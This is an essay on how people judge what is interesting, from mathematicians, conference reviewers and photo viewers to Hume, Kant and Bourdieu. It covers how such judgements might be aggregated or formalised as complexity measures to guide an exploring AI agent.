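Individual authors have stable tastes of their own. Gangloff studied 500 prolific authors, treating the results they stated in a paper's introduction as the ones they had singled out. He split each author's papers into two halves and used each half separately to estimate the author's deviation. If the deviations were noise, the two estimates would be unrelated. Their correlation was between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how strongly the method shrank the deviations, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors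 and 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same category. However, individual tastes are hard to measure from a median of 19 papers, and allowing for them raised the AUROC on new papers by only 0.008.

Agreement within Mathlib could simply reflect what one community has learned to value. Gangloff therefore regards interest as more objective the more widely other communities share it, and tests the weights fitted to Mathlib on two other formal libraries. In Metamath, they predict which theorems are on the list of 100 famous ones almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). In HOL Light, they do better than the library's own weights on theorems named after a person (0.749 against 0.715). They fail on Metamath's other named results, such as the commutative law, with a below-chance score of 0.416.

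The success with the famous theorems is limited evidence that people agree, because Mathlib's curators track the same list of 100. The test shows that the features still work in a different proof system, but the judgement they predict comes from the same people. The theorems named after people are a somewhat better test, though HOL Light has only 55 of them and the names come from a history that all mathematicians share.

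Gangloff also asked a language model to rate the theorems. When given the proofs, the model did about as well as the features on marked and named results and better on the curated lists. He concludes that the model has learned the canon, the results that people teach and survey, and that nobody could work out this part of what mathematicians value from a statement and its proof. The features were much weaker on mathematical definitions, where they scored 0.609 and later use was a better guide.

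Gangloff acknowledges the other limits. Nearly all his evaluators are groups, and all come from one mathematical culture, so he describes their agreement as intersubjective. A weighted sum can't express a preference such as "long proofs are interesting unless they are routine". He also takes selection as a sign of interest, although a curator may list a theorem because it is easy to teach, and an author may cite a lemma because a proof needs it. Asking people directly, as Mishra and colleagues did with competition problems, avoids this problem but yields far fewer judgements. Gangloff's best defence is that fame distorts which results are named and teaching distorts which enter curricula, but neither determines which results contributors mark in a file. A pattern common to all the practices therefore probably has another source, though that source could be a shared education.

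### Two committees, one pile of papers

Individual experts agree much less than these groups. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, have twice sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, the organisers Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report that the 2014 committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%). Committees that accepted the same proportion at random would have disagreed on 35.1%.

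In 2021, the two committees agreed on 77% of papers, but most of that agreement was on which papers to reject. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The committees accepted 99 of the same papers, compared with about 46 expected by chance. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

Reviewers judge correctness as well as interest, so these figures don't measure agreement about interest alone. The choice of papers for talks and other special attention is a closer measure, because organisers also consider how much a paper will interest a broad audience. One committee picked 29 papers and the other picked 25. They had three in common, compared with about one expected by chance. The numbers are small, and agreement on rare honours is harder to reach, but this overlap is no evidence that experts agree more about interest than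 about quality.

Lack of understanding can't explain all of this disagreement. In a survey by the same organisers, people who had written several papers together disagreed on which of their joint papers was better roughly a third of the time, though they presumably understood their own work, including the proofs.

Agreement also depends on what the judges are comparing. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, publishes its reviewers' ratings. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that two reviewers' first readings of the same paper correlated at 0.27 in 2023 and only 0.19 in 2027. A simulated rerun of the 2027 conference with new reviewers accepted only 47% of the same papers, compared with 32% for a random draw. Between 2023 and 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, reviewers of a single paper disagreed no more than before,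 so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the decline. The papers had moved closer together, with fewer clear accepts and more in the middle, so an ordinary difference of opinion was enough to reverse their order.

Measured agreement will also fall as a robot improves. If it offers the family a choice between slicing a potato and moving a fork two centimetres, everyone will agree. Once it has learned to leave out the silly tasks, the family will be choosing between baking bread and fixing the radio, and they will agree less often even though nobody's taste has changed. A figure for agreement therefore means little unless the builder also reports which tasks people were choosing between.

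Running every review twice takes a lot of work, but it may not be necessary. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ICLR's ordinary ratings to estimate how often two committees would disagree. With three reviewers per paper, its simulation matches the NeurIPS figure for 2021.

Letting judges talk is another way to increase agreement, but it may not improve their choices. At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the paper. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the same kind of score changes with no new information about the papers. Agreement still rose, from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged among the best fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can correct mistakes, so their effect may be better than the simulated one. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, however,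 discussion increased agreement within each committee but hardly changed agreement between the two. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. A builder who wants to know how far people agree should collect their choices before they talk to each other.

### Common and personal interest in photographs

Mathematicians and reviewers share years of training, whereas research on photographs tests agreement among people who share only everyday experience. It also shows how much the results depend on the form of the question. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) showed 1,000 everyday photographs to paid online workers, five for each picture, and asked whether the picture was interesting to them. For 99.9% of the pictures, most of the five said yes. The researchers suspect that asking people to look for something interesting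 leads them to find it.

They then showed the same pictures in pairs and asked which was more interesting. At least four of the five workers agreed on 56.3% of the pairs. Random answers would produce that level of agreement on 37.5% of pairs, so the workers agreed modestly more often than chance would predict. They earned one cent per answer and left comments such as "NEAT", so some of the disagreement is probably due to haste. The majority answer is also harder for any model to predict when people are split. The researchers tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the pairs where its answer did not depend on the order of the pictures. It matched the majority on 73.8% of the pairs where people agreed and on 56.5% of the others.

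In their 2024 study, Abdullahu and Grabner looked at what people had liked of their own accord. They collected 504,241 pictures that 2,337 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr had marked as favourites, and sorted them by content into 119 groups. The common interest of a group is the fraction of users who liked at least one picture in it:

common interest = users with at least one favourite in the group ÷ all users

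Landscapes and sunsets scored highest, at 0.65, while Star Wars figurines scored 0.14. The score measures only how widely an interest is shared. Immertreu, Abdullahu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analyses of Visual Interestingness in Multimodal Transformers* that a picture with a low score is not necessarily dull, since it may appeal strongly to a small community. Someone with one sunset among their favourites counts as much as someone with 900 pictures of figurines, and every picture in a group gets the same score regardless of its quality.

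Popularity rankings favour common interests over personal ones. Abdullahu and Grabner divided their collection into thirds, from the most common interests to the most personal, and then examined 149,457 pictures from Flickr's "Interestingness" category. About 77% of them fell into the most common third and 6% into the most personal. An agent that learned from such a ranking would learn mostly about common interests, such as sunsets. For a household robot, the distinction matters more when it is helping one person spend a free afternoon, perhaps repairing a radio, than when it is making dinner for the whole family.

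### Why groups agree more than individuals do

Most of the gap between Gangloff's high shares and the reviewers' disagreement comes from averaging. If each worker has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular photograph in every pair, two workers will choose the same one 58% of the time. At least four out of five workers will agree on 56% of pairs, which is almost exactly what Abdullahu and Grabner found. If two separate panels of five each decide by majority, the panels will agree on 73% of pairs, and two panels of 25 will agree on 97%. Larger panels agree more because personal preferences cancel out and leave the small shared tendency, even though individuals agree no more than before.

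Scores behave in the same way. Cortes and Lawrence split each NeurIPS score into an opinion of the paper that all reviewers share, a reviewer's general habit of marking high or low, and that reviewer's personal view of the paper. The variances of these parts, meaning how much each makes the scores spread out, were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the marking habits are out of the way, about half of what makes scores differ is personal. With n reviewers on each of two committees, the correlation between the committees' averages should be

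1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27/n)

which is 0.50 for single reviewers, 0.75 for committees of three and 0.91 for committees of ten.

The real committees of 2014, with about three reviewers each, reached a correlation of only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as a match for the predicted 0.50, but that figure applies to single reviewers. A correlation of 0.55 between committees implies one of about 0.29 between two individuals, close to the 0.27 that Arbuzov and colleagues estimate for ICLR in 2023. Discussion could explain the gap between 0.29 and the predicted 0.50. If reviewers on the same committee had already influenced one another, the calculation behind the prediction would count some of their committee's own consensus as opinion shared by all reviewers.

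Gangloff's evaluators in Mathlib already reflect this averaging. Many contributors and maintainers jointly decide what to mark, list and name, so most of their personal differences have probably cancelled out. A share of 91% for such a group is compatible with a correlation of 0.3 between two of its members. An agent that serves a whole field can rely on the 91% figure, but one that works for a single mathematician has to allow for the 0.3 correlation.

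Some of the personal part is taste and some is mood or haste, and averaging can't separate them. The builder has to ask the same people again, soon enough that they haven't learned much in between. If a worker reverses a third of their choices within a week, much of their disagreement with other people is noise, and more answers will help. If they repeat nearly all of their choices, the disagreement is a matter of taste. In the NeurIPS experiments, no reviewer judged the same paper twice. Gangloff's split of each author's papers is a similar test. The stable taste it detects is small, though it can detect only tastes that his features describe.

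A larger panel also makes the majority's preference look more universal than it is. Suppose 60% of owners would rather see their robot bake bread and 40% would rather see it fix a radio. Two panels of a thousand owners each will almost certainly both vote for bread. A builder could then truthfully report that the panels agreed, even though about 400 people in each preferred the radio.

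## Choosing whose judgement counts

A vote of 600 to 400 for bread over radios shows which task is more popular, but the builder still has to decide what to do about the 400. Perhaps the few owners who have repaired a radio should count for more than the rest. The builder settles these questions, knowingly or not, by choosing who labels the data and how to combine the labels. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whose judgement should count, mostly for poems and paintings. Their arguments apply fairly well to judging what is interesting, with some adjustments.

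### Hume's good judges

Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* begins with two common beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who feels it, so nobody's feeling can be wrong. The other is that some judgements of beauty are ridiculous. Hume compares ranking the minor poet John Ogilby alongside John Milton to calling a molehill as high as Tenerife.

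Hume answers that people share the same basic responses but are often in no state to have them, much as someone with a fever cannot judge flavours. The standard of taste is therefore the "joint verdict" of people who are fit to judge. He lists five marks of such people, and a builder could look for each one in the people who label a robot's kitchen tasks.

| Mark | What Hume means by it | A possible check on a labeller |
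|---|---|---|
| Strong sense | Sees how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose | Can explain what slicing the potato makes possible next |
| Delicacy | Notices small ingredients in a mixture | Spots the one step that differs between two recipes |
| Practice | Has long experience of this kind of thing, and looks more than once | Has cooked for years, and watches each task twice |
| Comparison | Knows better and worse examples | Has watched many robots, good and bad |
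| Freedom from prejudice | Sets aside friendship, envy and local habit | Does not know which company built the robot |

A builder who followed Hume would hire perhaps a dozen cooks out of hundreds of applicants and ignore everyone else's votes.

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good except for a hint of leather, the other except for a hint of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. The key proves that the kinsmen detected something real, but not that it made the wine worse, since a drinker could enjoy the hint of leather without being wrong. Similarly, the checks in the table can establish that a labeller sees the tasks accurately, but not that the labeller prefers the right one.

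### Breaking the circle

Critics have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's version of the charge: good works are the ones good critics approve, good critics are the ones with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are the ones who approve good works. A builder can easily fall into this circle by keeping only the cooks who prefer the "right" tasks in a trial round. The finished labels will then mostly repeat the builder's own taste.

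Kivy replies that only practice and comparison depend on knowing which works are good, so most of the circularity disappears. An examiner can test someone's reasoning or look for signs of prejudice without any view about poetry. Windsor accepts this for good sense and freedom from prejudice but thinks delicacy is a bigger problem than Kivy realised. A delicate judge has to notice the ingredients and also respond to them with the proper feeling. A key at the bottom of the barrel can confirm that the judge noticed the ingredients, but not that the feeling was proper.

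Another philosopher, Jeffrey Wieand, points out that the circle affects only our ability to find good judges. They might exist, and their verdict might be the standard, even if nobody could identify them. Windsor answers that such a standard would be useless in practice and that we would have no reason to believe in it. A builder has to agree, because they need to identify judges in order to hire them.

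Windsor's own solution is the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in both ancient Athens and Hume's London, so people can identify some good works without first deciding who the good critics are. They can then draw general rules from those works and use them to find out whose taste is delicate. By analogy, a builder could test labellers on old cases whose value is settled and then trust the successful ones with new cases.

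This breaks the circle, but survival is an imperfect guide to quality. Schools decide which books most people read, so a candidate may pass the test simply by having paid attention at school. Hume was as sure that Joseph Addison was better than John Bunyan as he was that Milton was better than Ogilby. Yet Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now a classic, and few people outside universities read Addison.

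The test is harder to run for interest, because people lose interest in a question once everyone knows the answer. The equivalent of Homer would be a question that proved well worth pursuing, but a labeller who already knows how it turned out can pass from memory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes a further worry, that escaping the circle may start a regress. Someone has to judge whether a critic's comparisons were the right ones, and someone else has to judge that person. Hume answers that these are questions of fact, which people can argue over with evidence. A builder can stop the regress in the same way, by publishing how the labellers were tested and answering the objections people raise.

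### Whether an ideal judge would make taste objective

Even good judges disagree. Hume says that a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and he blames nobody for it. Some scholars avoid this difficulty by taking Hume's judges to be ideal figures who never differ, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that other scholars reject this reading and that Hume never uses the phrase "ideal critics".

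The idea of an ideal judge helps us decide what "interesting" might mean. Philosophers call a property response-dependent if a thing has it because of how certain people would respond under certain conditions. On this account, a conjecture is interesting if suitable judges would be interested in it after studying it properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of property to the buoyancy of cork, though it casts doubt on whether Hume thought of beauty this way. Cork is buoyant even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, a conjecture could be interesting even if nobody has read it, and people who misunderstood it could all be wrong to call it dull.

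That is a real kind of objectivity, because it allows for mistakes. How far it goes depends on whether all suitable judges would respond alike. If they would, the truth does not depend on what any actual person feels. If the twenty-year-old and the fifty-year-old would still differ after studying the matter fully, the relativist is right about that case. The conjecture is interesting to one kind of judge and dull to the other, and there is no further fact about which of them is correct. Idealising the judges removes disagreements that come from ignorance or haste, but it may leave the rest unresolved. It also leaves the original problem of deciding which judges are suitable.

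A builder cannot hire an ideal judge but can bring real judges a little closer to the ideal, for example by letting them try both tasks and answer again a week later. If the cook and the toddler still want different things after that, neither is making a mistake that better information would fix.

A separate difficulty is explaining why anyone else should care what the good judges like. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) discusses whether Hume's judges set an ideal for other people's aesthetic lives. Suppose expert cooks choose a family's sauces for a month and the family is bored throughout. The cooks may have noticed more in the sauces than the family did, but they were choosing for the family.

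### Kant and the claim on everyone

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), separates what is agreeable from what is beautiful. People who enjoy Canary wine should say only that it is agreeable to them, but people who call a building beautiful claim that everyone else ought to agree. They are not predicting agreement, since they know that others may refuse it. They also cannot prove their claim, because no rule lists the features that make a building beautiful.

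People treat taste as subjective and then argue about it as though someone could be right. Kant called this puzzle the antinomy of taste. As an essay in Epoché Magazine points out, a consistent subjectivist would have no basis for arguing with someone who calls *Cats* a masterpiece.

Kant thinks we can legitimately expect everyone to agree with our judgements of beauty because pleasure in beauty comes from imagination and understanding working freely together, and all people have both. This might explain why agreement is possible, but it does not establish who is right when two people disagree. It also fits judgements of beauty better than judgements of what is interesting. Kant's judge must have no stake in the object, but the owner of a blocked drain has a large stake and may be an excellent judge of whether the blockage is worth investigating.

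Kant's distinction still affects how a builder should word the question. "Which task would you enjoy watching?" asks labellers what they find agreeable. A builder who wants them to judge on everyone's behalf, and so give answers that other labellers can challenge, can ask "Which task should anyone who understood both find more worth exploring?"

Kant also insists that people judge for themselves. He describes a young poet who will not give up his poem because the public and his friends dislike it. The poet changes his mind only when practice has sharpened his own judgement. On this view, anyone may label the data as long as they answer independently, and the builder should hesitate before treating a single dissenting answer as noise.

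### Taste as a product of class and training

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that Hume and Kant had mistaken the habits of educated people for human nature. For *Distinction* (1979), he surveyed 1,217 people in France in the 1960s. He asked them whether subjects such as a sunset, a car crash, some cabbages and the bark of a tree would make a beautiful, interesting, meaningless or ugly photograph. People with more schooling were more likely to say that the cabbages or the bark would make a beautiful one. Musical taste also varied with class. *The Well-Tempered Clavier* was popular among university teachers and *The Blue Danube* among manual workers.

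Bourdieu concluded that people acquire taste from family and school and then use it, often without noticing, to set themselves apart from people of lower status. On this view, Kant's judge with no stake in anything is someone privileged enough not to need one. Bourdieu's followers could cite Hume, who writes that the coarsest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration. Hume does not seem to consider that the peasant might know enough about fields to see what the painter got wrong.

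This worry also arises in mathematics. In *A critique of the mathematical economy*, Gutiérrez (2026) asks what gives a mathematical paper its value, denies that citations alone determine a researcher's standing, and tries to uncover the "hidden dynamics of prestige". If prestige shapes what mathematicians call interesting, a model trained on their choices will learn who is prestigious.

The usual objection to Bourdieu is that the origin of a taste does not determine whether it is a good one. An algebraist's training made her care about groups, but it also taught her to understand them. Hume would also expect taste to correlate with schooling, since schools provide practice and comparison. To distinguish the two explanations, a builder can compare people who know the same amount but grew up differently. If labellers pass the checks in Hume's table and their choices still follow their parents'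 occupations, skill does not explain that pattern.

Bourdieu's findings are a reason to recruit labellers from several backgrounds and to record who they were, rather than describing a dozen cooks from the same college only as "experts". Choosing people without training would not remove the influence of background, because they have backgrounds too.

### A hundred people and three problems

Suppose a science museum has an agent that explores mathematics for its visitors. The museum asks 45 children, 30 teachers and 25 research mathematicians to rank three problems for the agent to work on next:

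- *Dominoes:* which shapes cut from a chessboard can dominoes cover exactly?
- *Cake:* how can several people share a cake so that nobody prefers someone else's slice?
- *Squares:* which whole numbers are the sum of two square numbers?

To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone within a group gives the same ranking.

| Group | People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 45 | Dominoes | Cake | Squares |
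| Teachers | 30 | Cake | Squares | Dominoes |
| Mathematicians | 25 | Squares | Cake | Dominoes |

The museum's choice of counting method decides whether dominoes or cake wins. Dominoes has the most first choices, with 45, though not a majority. Cake wins if the museum compares the problems two at a time, beating dominoes by 55 votes to 45 and squares by 75 to 25. Cake also has the best average rank, at 1.70, compared with 2.10 for dominoes and 2.20 for squares.

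It can also change the result by inviting different people. If 90 children had come, dominoes would have won on all three counts, even with the same problems and no change in anyone's taste. When a builder collects labels from whoever turns up, the result depends on who happened to attend.

Pairwise votes can even fail to produce an order. If the mathematicians preferred dominoes to cake, dominoes would beat cake by 70 to 30, cake would beat squares by 75 to 25, and squares would beat dominoes by 55 to 45. Political theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. A preference model that gives each problem a single score cannot reproduce the cycle, because dominoes would have to score higher than cake, cake higher than squares, and squares higher than dominoes. The model will still output an order, so the builder may never learn that the panel's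 votes didn't produce one.

Rankings also leave out how much people care. Under the original rankings, everyone could give 10 points to their first choice and none to their last. If second choices get 5 points, cake wins with an average of 6.5 against 4.5 for dominoes, but if second choices get only 2, dominoes wins by 4.5 to 4.4. But averaging the points assumes that a child's 10 means the same as a mathematician's.

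The museum could avoid all this by training one model per person or per group, so that children see dominoes and mathematicians see sums of squares. This works well when people can explore separately. But it needs more labels from each person, and Gangloff's attempt to fit individual mathematicians' tastes improved his predictions very little. A child who has never seen sums of squares would also probably not see them at the museum.

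The remaining option is to keep the whole spread of opinion, so the record for dominoes would be "first for 45, last for 55" instead of 2.10. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several ways for an AI system to serve people who disagree. The system can present the full range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular group's viewpoint on request, or match the proportions of opinion in a population. In the museum, matching proportions would mean that the agent spends 45% of its time on dominoes, 30% on cake and 25% on squares.

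If second choices are worth 5 points, sharing the time gives people an average of about 5.0, against 6.5 for working on cake alone. But those points describe only the next problem. After the agent has explored cake-cutting for a month, even the teachers may be tired of it, whereas an agent on the shared schedule will have started on every topic. The shared schedule is therefore more attractive for an agent that keeps exploring than it would be for a one-off decision.

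No rule for counting votes can show that these three groups should have been the voters. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers should align a system with standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A museum guide, a classroom tutor and a research assistant could then follow different tastes, and nobody would need to find a single blend of children's and mathematicians' tastes that is correct for all purposes.

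*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that people who reasonably disagree with a system's outputs on moral questions lack good reason to accept them, whether its developers used crowdsourcing, training on human feedback or a written list of principles. Disagreements about what is interesting are usually milder, because an agent can explore one person's interests today and another's tomorrow. They become more like moral disagreements when there is only enough money for one research programme and people who preferred a different one have helped to pay for it.

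### Mathematicians as owners of mathematics

The museum could also let the mathematicians decide alone. Hume would approve if they were the best judges. Braverman (2026) offers a different reason in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*: mathematicians are responsible for mathematics. Mark Braverman, of Princeton University, published the essay on Scott Aaronson's blog on 4 December 2026.

Braverman argues that, while proofs were hard to produce, mathematicians could mostly judge a result by whether it advanced an established goal or overcame a notorious obstacle. Now that machines produce proofs on demand, mathematicians have to decide openly what counts as good research. All theorems are equally true, and most have no direct practical use, so in his view their significance comes from the value people assign to them.

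Braverman responds to the complaint that mathematicians are moving the goalposts by saying that this is part of their job. If someone invented alchemy and gold lost its value the same day, nobody would blame the appraisers. He accepts that AI can help to explore and evaluate questions, "but a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

It seems right that AI cannot decide what matters to mathematicians, but a model of taste could still predict it, provided mathematicians can overrule the model and change their minds. Similarly, a biographer cannot decide what mattered to G. H. Hardy but may still get it right. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematicians to remain necessary for prioritising questions, but concede that AI may eventually become better at this too. Braverman would presumably ask what "better" means here, since he regards humans as the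 reference point rather than as competitors.

The bigger difficulty is deciding who belongs to "us". The appraisers in Braverman's analogy estimate what buyers will pay for gold rather than set its price. In mathematics, the counterparts of those buyers include engineers, students and taxpayers. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh writes that practitioners must renegotiate with each other and with society what mathematics is. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), thinks the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries.

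Mathematicians also disagree among themselves. Braverman mentions colleagues who care most about understanding, competition, joy, education or applications, and he wants the community to decide how to blend these views. This raises the museum's counting problem again, this time with mathematicians' views to count.

Mathematicians may not reward the work they say they value. *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) reports that almost five thousand mathematicians have signed a declaration that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding. *Only Anatevka* (Sussman, 2026) doubts that the profession's incentives are set up to produce understanding. An agent trained on what mathematicians say they value could therefore turn out quite different from one trained on what they hire and promote people for. Braverman's argument favours the first, since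 he wants mathematicians to choose their values deliberately, though the second might better predict how they behave.

Braverman adds that a community can be a credible reference point only while many of its members are doing the work. Hume would have agreed that good judges need practice. If mathematicians stopped working on problems because machines did it faster, their claim to be good judges would weaken within a generation, even if they kept their claim to own the subject.

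### Departing from present taste

All the options so far have the agent follow somebody's taste. In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (2024), Alice Helliwell, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, argues that we should not want an AI system to follow human taste completely in art. Helliwell supports what Martin Peterson calls moderate value alignment, the view that AI should share some but not all human values.

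She first argues that AI could easily depart from human taste. Some image-recognition systems, for example, rely more on texture than on shape, while people do the reverse. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, she imagines a system that notices that people like landscapes, concludes that they like green, and gives them lots of it. Another system might have such a high threshold for boredom that it finds endless tiny variations worthwhile, much like the robot with the forks.

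Neither example sounds like a reason to want misalignment, but Helliwell argues for it on the grounds that people are poor judges of what they will come to value. A system that always supplied what they currently like would never have produced a Van Gogh. She thinks AI's weirdness has already added something in a small way. Early image generators drew extra fingers and misplaced facial features, failing in ways that no human artist would, and some artists began to seek out these effects. Vlaad (2026) similarly treats "misalignment" as an aesthetic feature of some AI art. *Artificial Creativity and the Incomplete Aesthetic Experience* argues instead that AI images have less aesthetic value than human works because no intention lies behind them.

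One of the podcast's hosts suggests that Van Gogh may have appealed to values people already held, such as beauty, in which case a fully aligned system could have painted like him. Helliwell replies that a system has no access to values people have not yet discovered in themselves. This seems right for any model trained on past choices, but it also exposes a gap in her proposal. Most departures from human taste are just bad, and the only way to tell which ones are valuable is to wait and see whether people come to value them. Her argument justifies letting an agent ignore present taste for a while, but people must still make the final judgement.

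She also argues that an agent allowed to depart from taste still needs firm limits on what it may do to people. She imagines an AI system that learns that people enjoy dining in the dark, which sharpens their other senses, and then permanently damages their sight as a creative extension of the idea.

Whether the taste of their time would have excluded past discoveries depends heavily on how people's judgements are combined. Van Gogh sold little in his lifetime, but the critic Albert Aurier praised him in print in 1890, while he was still alive. The audience at the 1913 premiere of Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* was hostile, yet less than a year later admirers carried the composer out of a Paris concert of it on their shoulders. Before Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote to Hardy, he had by most accounts tried two other Cambridge mathematicians, who did not help him. A majority vote of the three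 would have turned him down, and an average of their opinions would probably have done so too. A record of all three opinions would have shown that Hardy thought the letters extraordinary.

These stories suggest that averaging judgements is more dangerous to discovery than taste itself. But they are weak evidence, because we hear only about rejected work that later succeeded. For every Ramanujan, Cambridge mathematicians must have received many letters that deserved no answer. We also hear only about work that somebody liked enough to preserve, so we should expect every example to have an early champion.

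Following a minority's taste has sometimes done more good than following popular demand would have. Juhász notes in his essay for Proofs and Prompts that people developed large parts of mathematics because they found them beautiful, and that many of the results later turned out to have practical uses. If the public had voted on which research was useful, they would probably have cut much of this work.

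New concepts are especially hard to judge early. Goedecke invents the "Goedecke set", which contains every whole number whose digits add up to a prime. Probably nobody cares about this set, but Goedecke thinks it can take years or decades of hard work to tell which concepts matter, so no panel can make that judgement on the day the agent proposes a concept.

The museum could therefore set aside part of the agent's time and divide it equally among its hundred judges, so that even a problem with one enthusiast could be explored. Since this wouldn't help problems that all hundred find dull, the museum might also let the agent pursue a few of those and keep the results for later visitors.

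## Writing interest down as a formula

The museum's hundred judges can rank three problems in an afternoon, but an exploring agent may propose thousands more before they finish. A builder who can't keep asking people could define interest with a formula that the agent calculates. The best way to test such a formula is to look for something dull that scores highly, because the agent will eventually find it too.

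### Coffee, oatmeal and entropy

The simplest idea is to reward variety, and the standard measure of variety is Shannon entropy. If a source produces outcome x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, a fair coin has 1 bit and a fair eight-sided die has 3. A robot that does the same thing every day scores nothing, which seems right.

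Entropy fails at the other extreme. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014, *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*) simulated a cup of coffee as a square grid, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swapped a random pair of neighbouring particles, one cream and one coffee. A few words are enough to describe the cup at the start, but once the liquids have mixed, an exact description of a 100 by 100 grid takes almost 10,000 bits, about one per cell. Entropy therefore keeps rising until the coffee is a uniform beige, whereas people would rather look at it halfway through, when the cream forms swirls.

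The same problem arises with oatmeal. A program can easily generate 10,000 bowls of plain oatmeal, with the oats in different positions in every bowl. The entropy is enormous, but the bowls will all look the same to a visitor.

Strictly, entropy is a property of a random source. For a single picture x, Aaronson and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest computer program that produces x. Nobody can calculate K(x) exactly in general, so they compress the picture with gzip, a file-compression program, and measure the size of the compressed file.

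To find the swirls, they first blur the picture by replacing each cell with the average of a small square around it and rounding that average to "mostly coffee", "mostly cream" or "mixed". Then they compress the blurred picture. Its compressed size is an estimate of K(f(x)), where f is the blurring, and they call this apparent complexity. It rose and then fell as the liquids mixed, while entropy kept rising. Blurring would also solve the oatmeal problem, since the bowls look alike once blurred.

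However, the rounding gave a misleading result in a second simulated cup, where any number of cream particles could share a cell. The measured apparent complexity rose and fell there too, even though Aaronson and colleagues prove that apparent complexity never becomes large in such a cup. They explain that rounding can create false structure because tiny fluctuations along the border between two categories look like a complicated edge, and they propose a correction.

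Someone also has to choose the blur. Aaronson and colleagues ask whether a blur matched to the human eye would measure a property of the coffee or only of the eye. They answer that physics suggests a natural choice, since particles interact only with their neighbours. That argument is convincing for coffee, but it is hard to say how to blur a conjecture in group theory.

### Separating pattern from accident

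Sophistication, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is an attempt to avoid choosing a blur. It splits the description of x into two parts. The first describes a set S of things that share x's pattern, and the second picks x out of that set, which takes log₂|S| bits if the set has |S| members. Only the first part counts:

soph(x) = the smallest K(S) for which S contains x and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c

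Here K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S, and c is a small allowance. The two parts together must therefore be almost as short as the shortest description of x.

A string of a million ones has low sophistication because a short program produces it. A million coin flips also have low sophistication, because S can be the set of all strings of that length, which is easy to describe, and the million random bits go into the second part of the description. All 10,000 bowls of oatmeal share the short description "oats scattered at random in a bowl".

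Aaronson and colleagues show that the half-mixed coffee does not score highly on sophistication. The swirls come from a simple starting position, a simple rule and a great many random swaps, so S can be the set of typical results of running that rule for that long. Describing this set takes very few bits, so the swirls count as accident. The same argument applies to almost anything that a short program produces using random choices. The argument would no longer work if the programs' running time were limited, and Aaronson and colleagues regard blurring as a very crude version of such a limit. Without a time limit, sophistication is also impossible to compute.

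### Measuring effort

Another approach is to measure how much work went into a thing. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which is roughly the time that the shortest program that produces the thing takes to run. The shortest programs for a string of ones and a string of coin flips both run quickly, so both strings are shallow. But Aaronson and colleagues object that a short, fast program can also produce a picture that people find complex, so running time is a doubtful guide.

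Lehman and Stanley (2012), in *Beyond Open-Endedness*, call a thing impressive if people can easily recognise that it was hard to make. They estimate this from its rarity and from the effort needed to re-create it, and they tested both measures on pictures from an image-breeding system. The measures distinguished between pictures bred under different reward schemes and helped explain why a particular picture was or was not impressive.

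A simple formula for rarity would be −log₂ of the share of pictures that have a feature, so a feature found in one picture in 1,024 would score 10 bits. Re-creation effort could be the number of pictures a fresh search goes through before it succeeds. Picbreeder's Skull would score extremely high on this measure, since Woolley and Stanley's searches never reproduced it.

But a particular screen of random static would do even better. Lehman and Stanley's definition excludes static because nobody can see any effort in it, so the definition depends on the viewer. A difficult proof may look like static to someone who has never studied the subject. People can also recognise the effort in a telephone directory copied out in perfect handwriting without finding it interesting.

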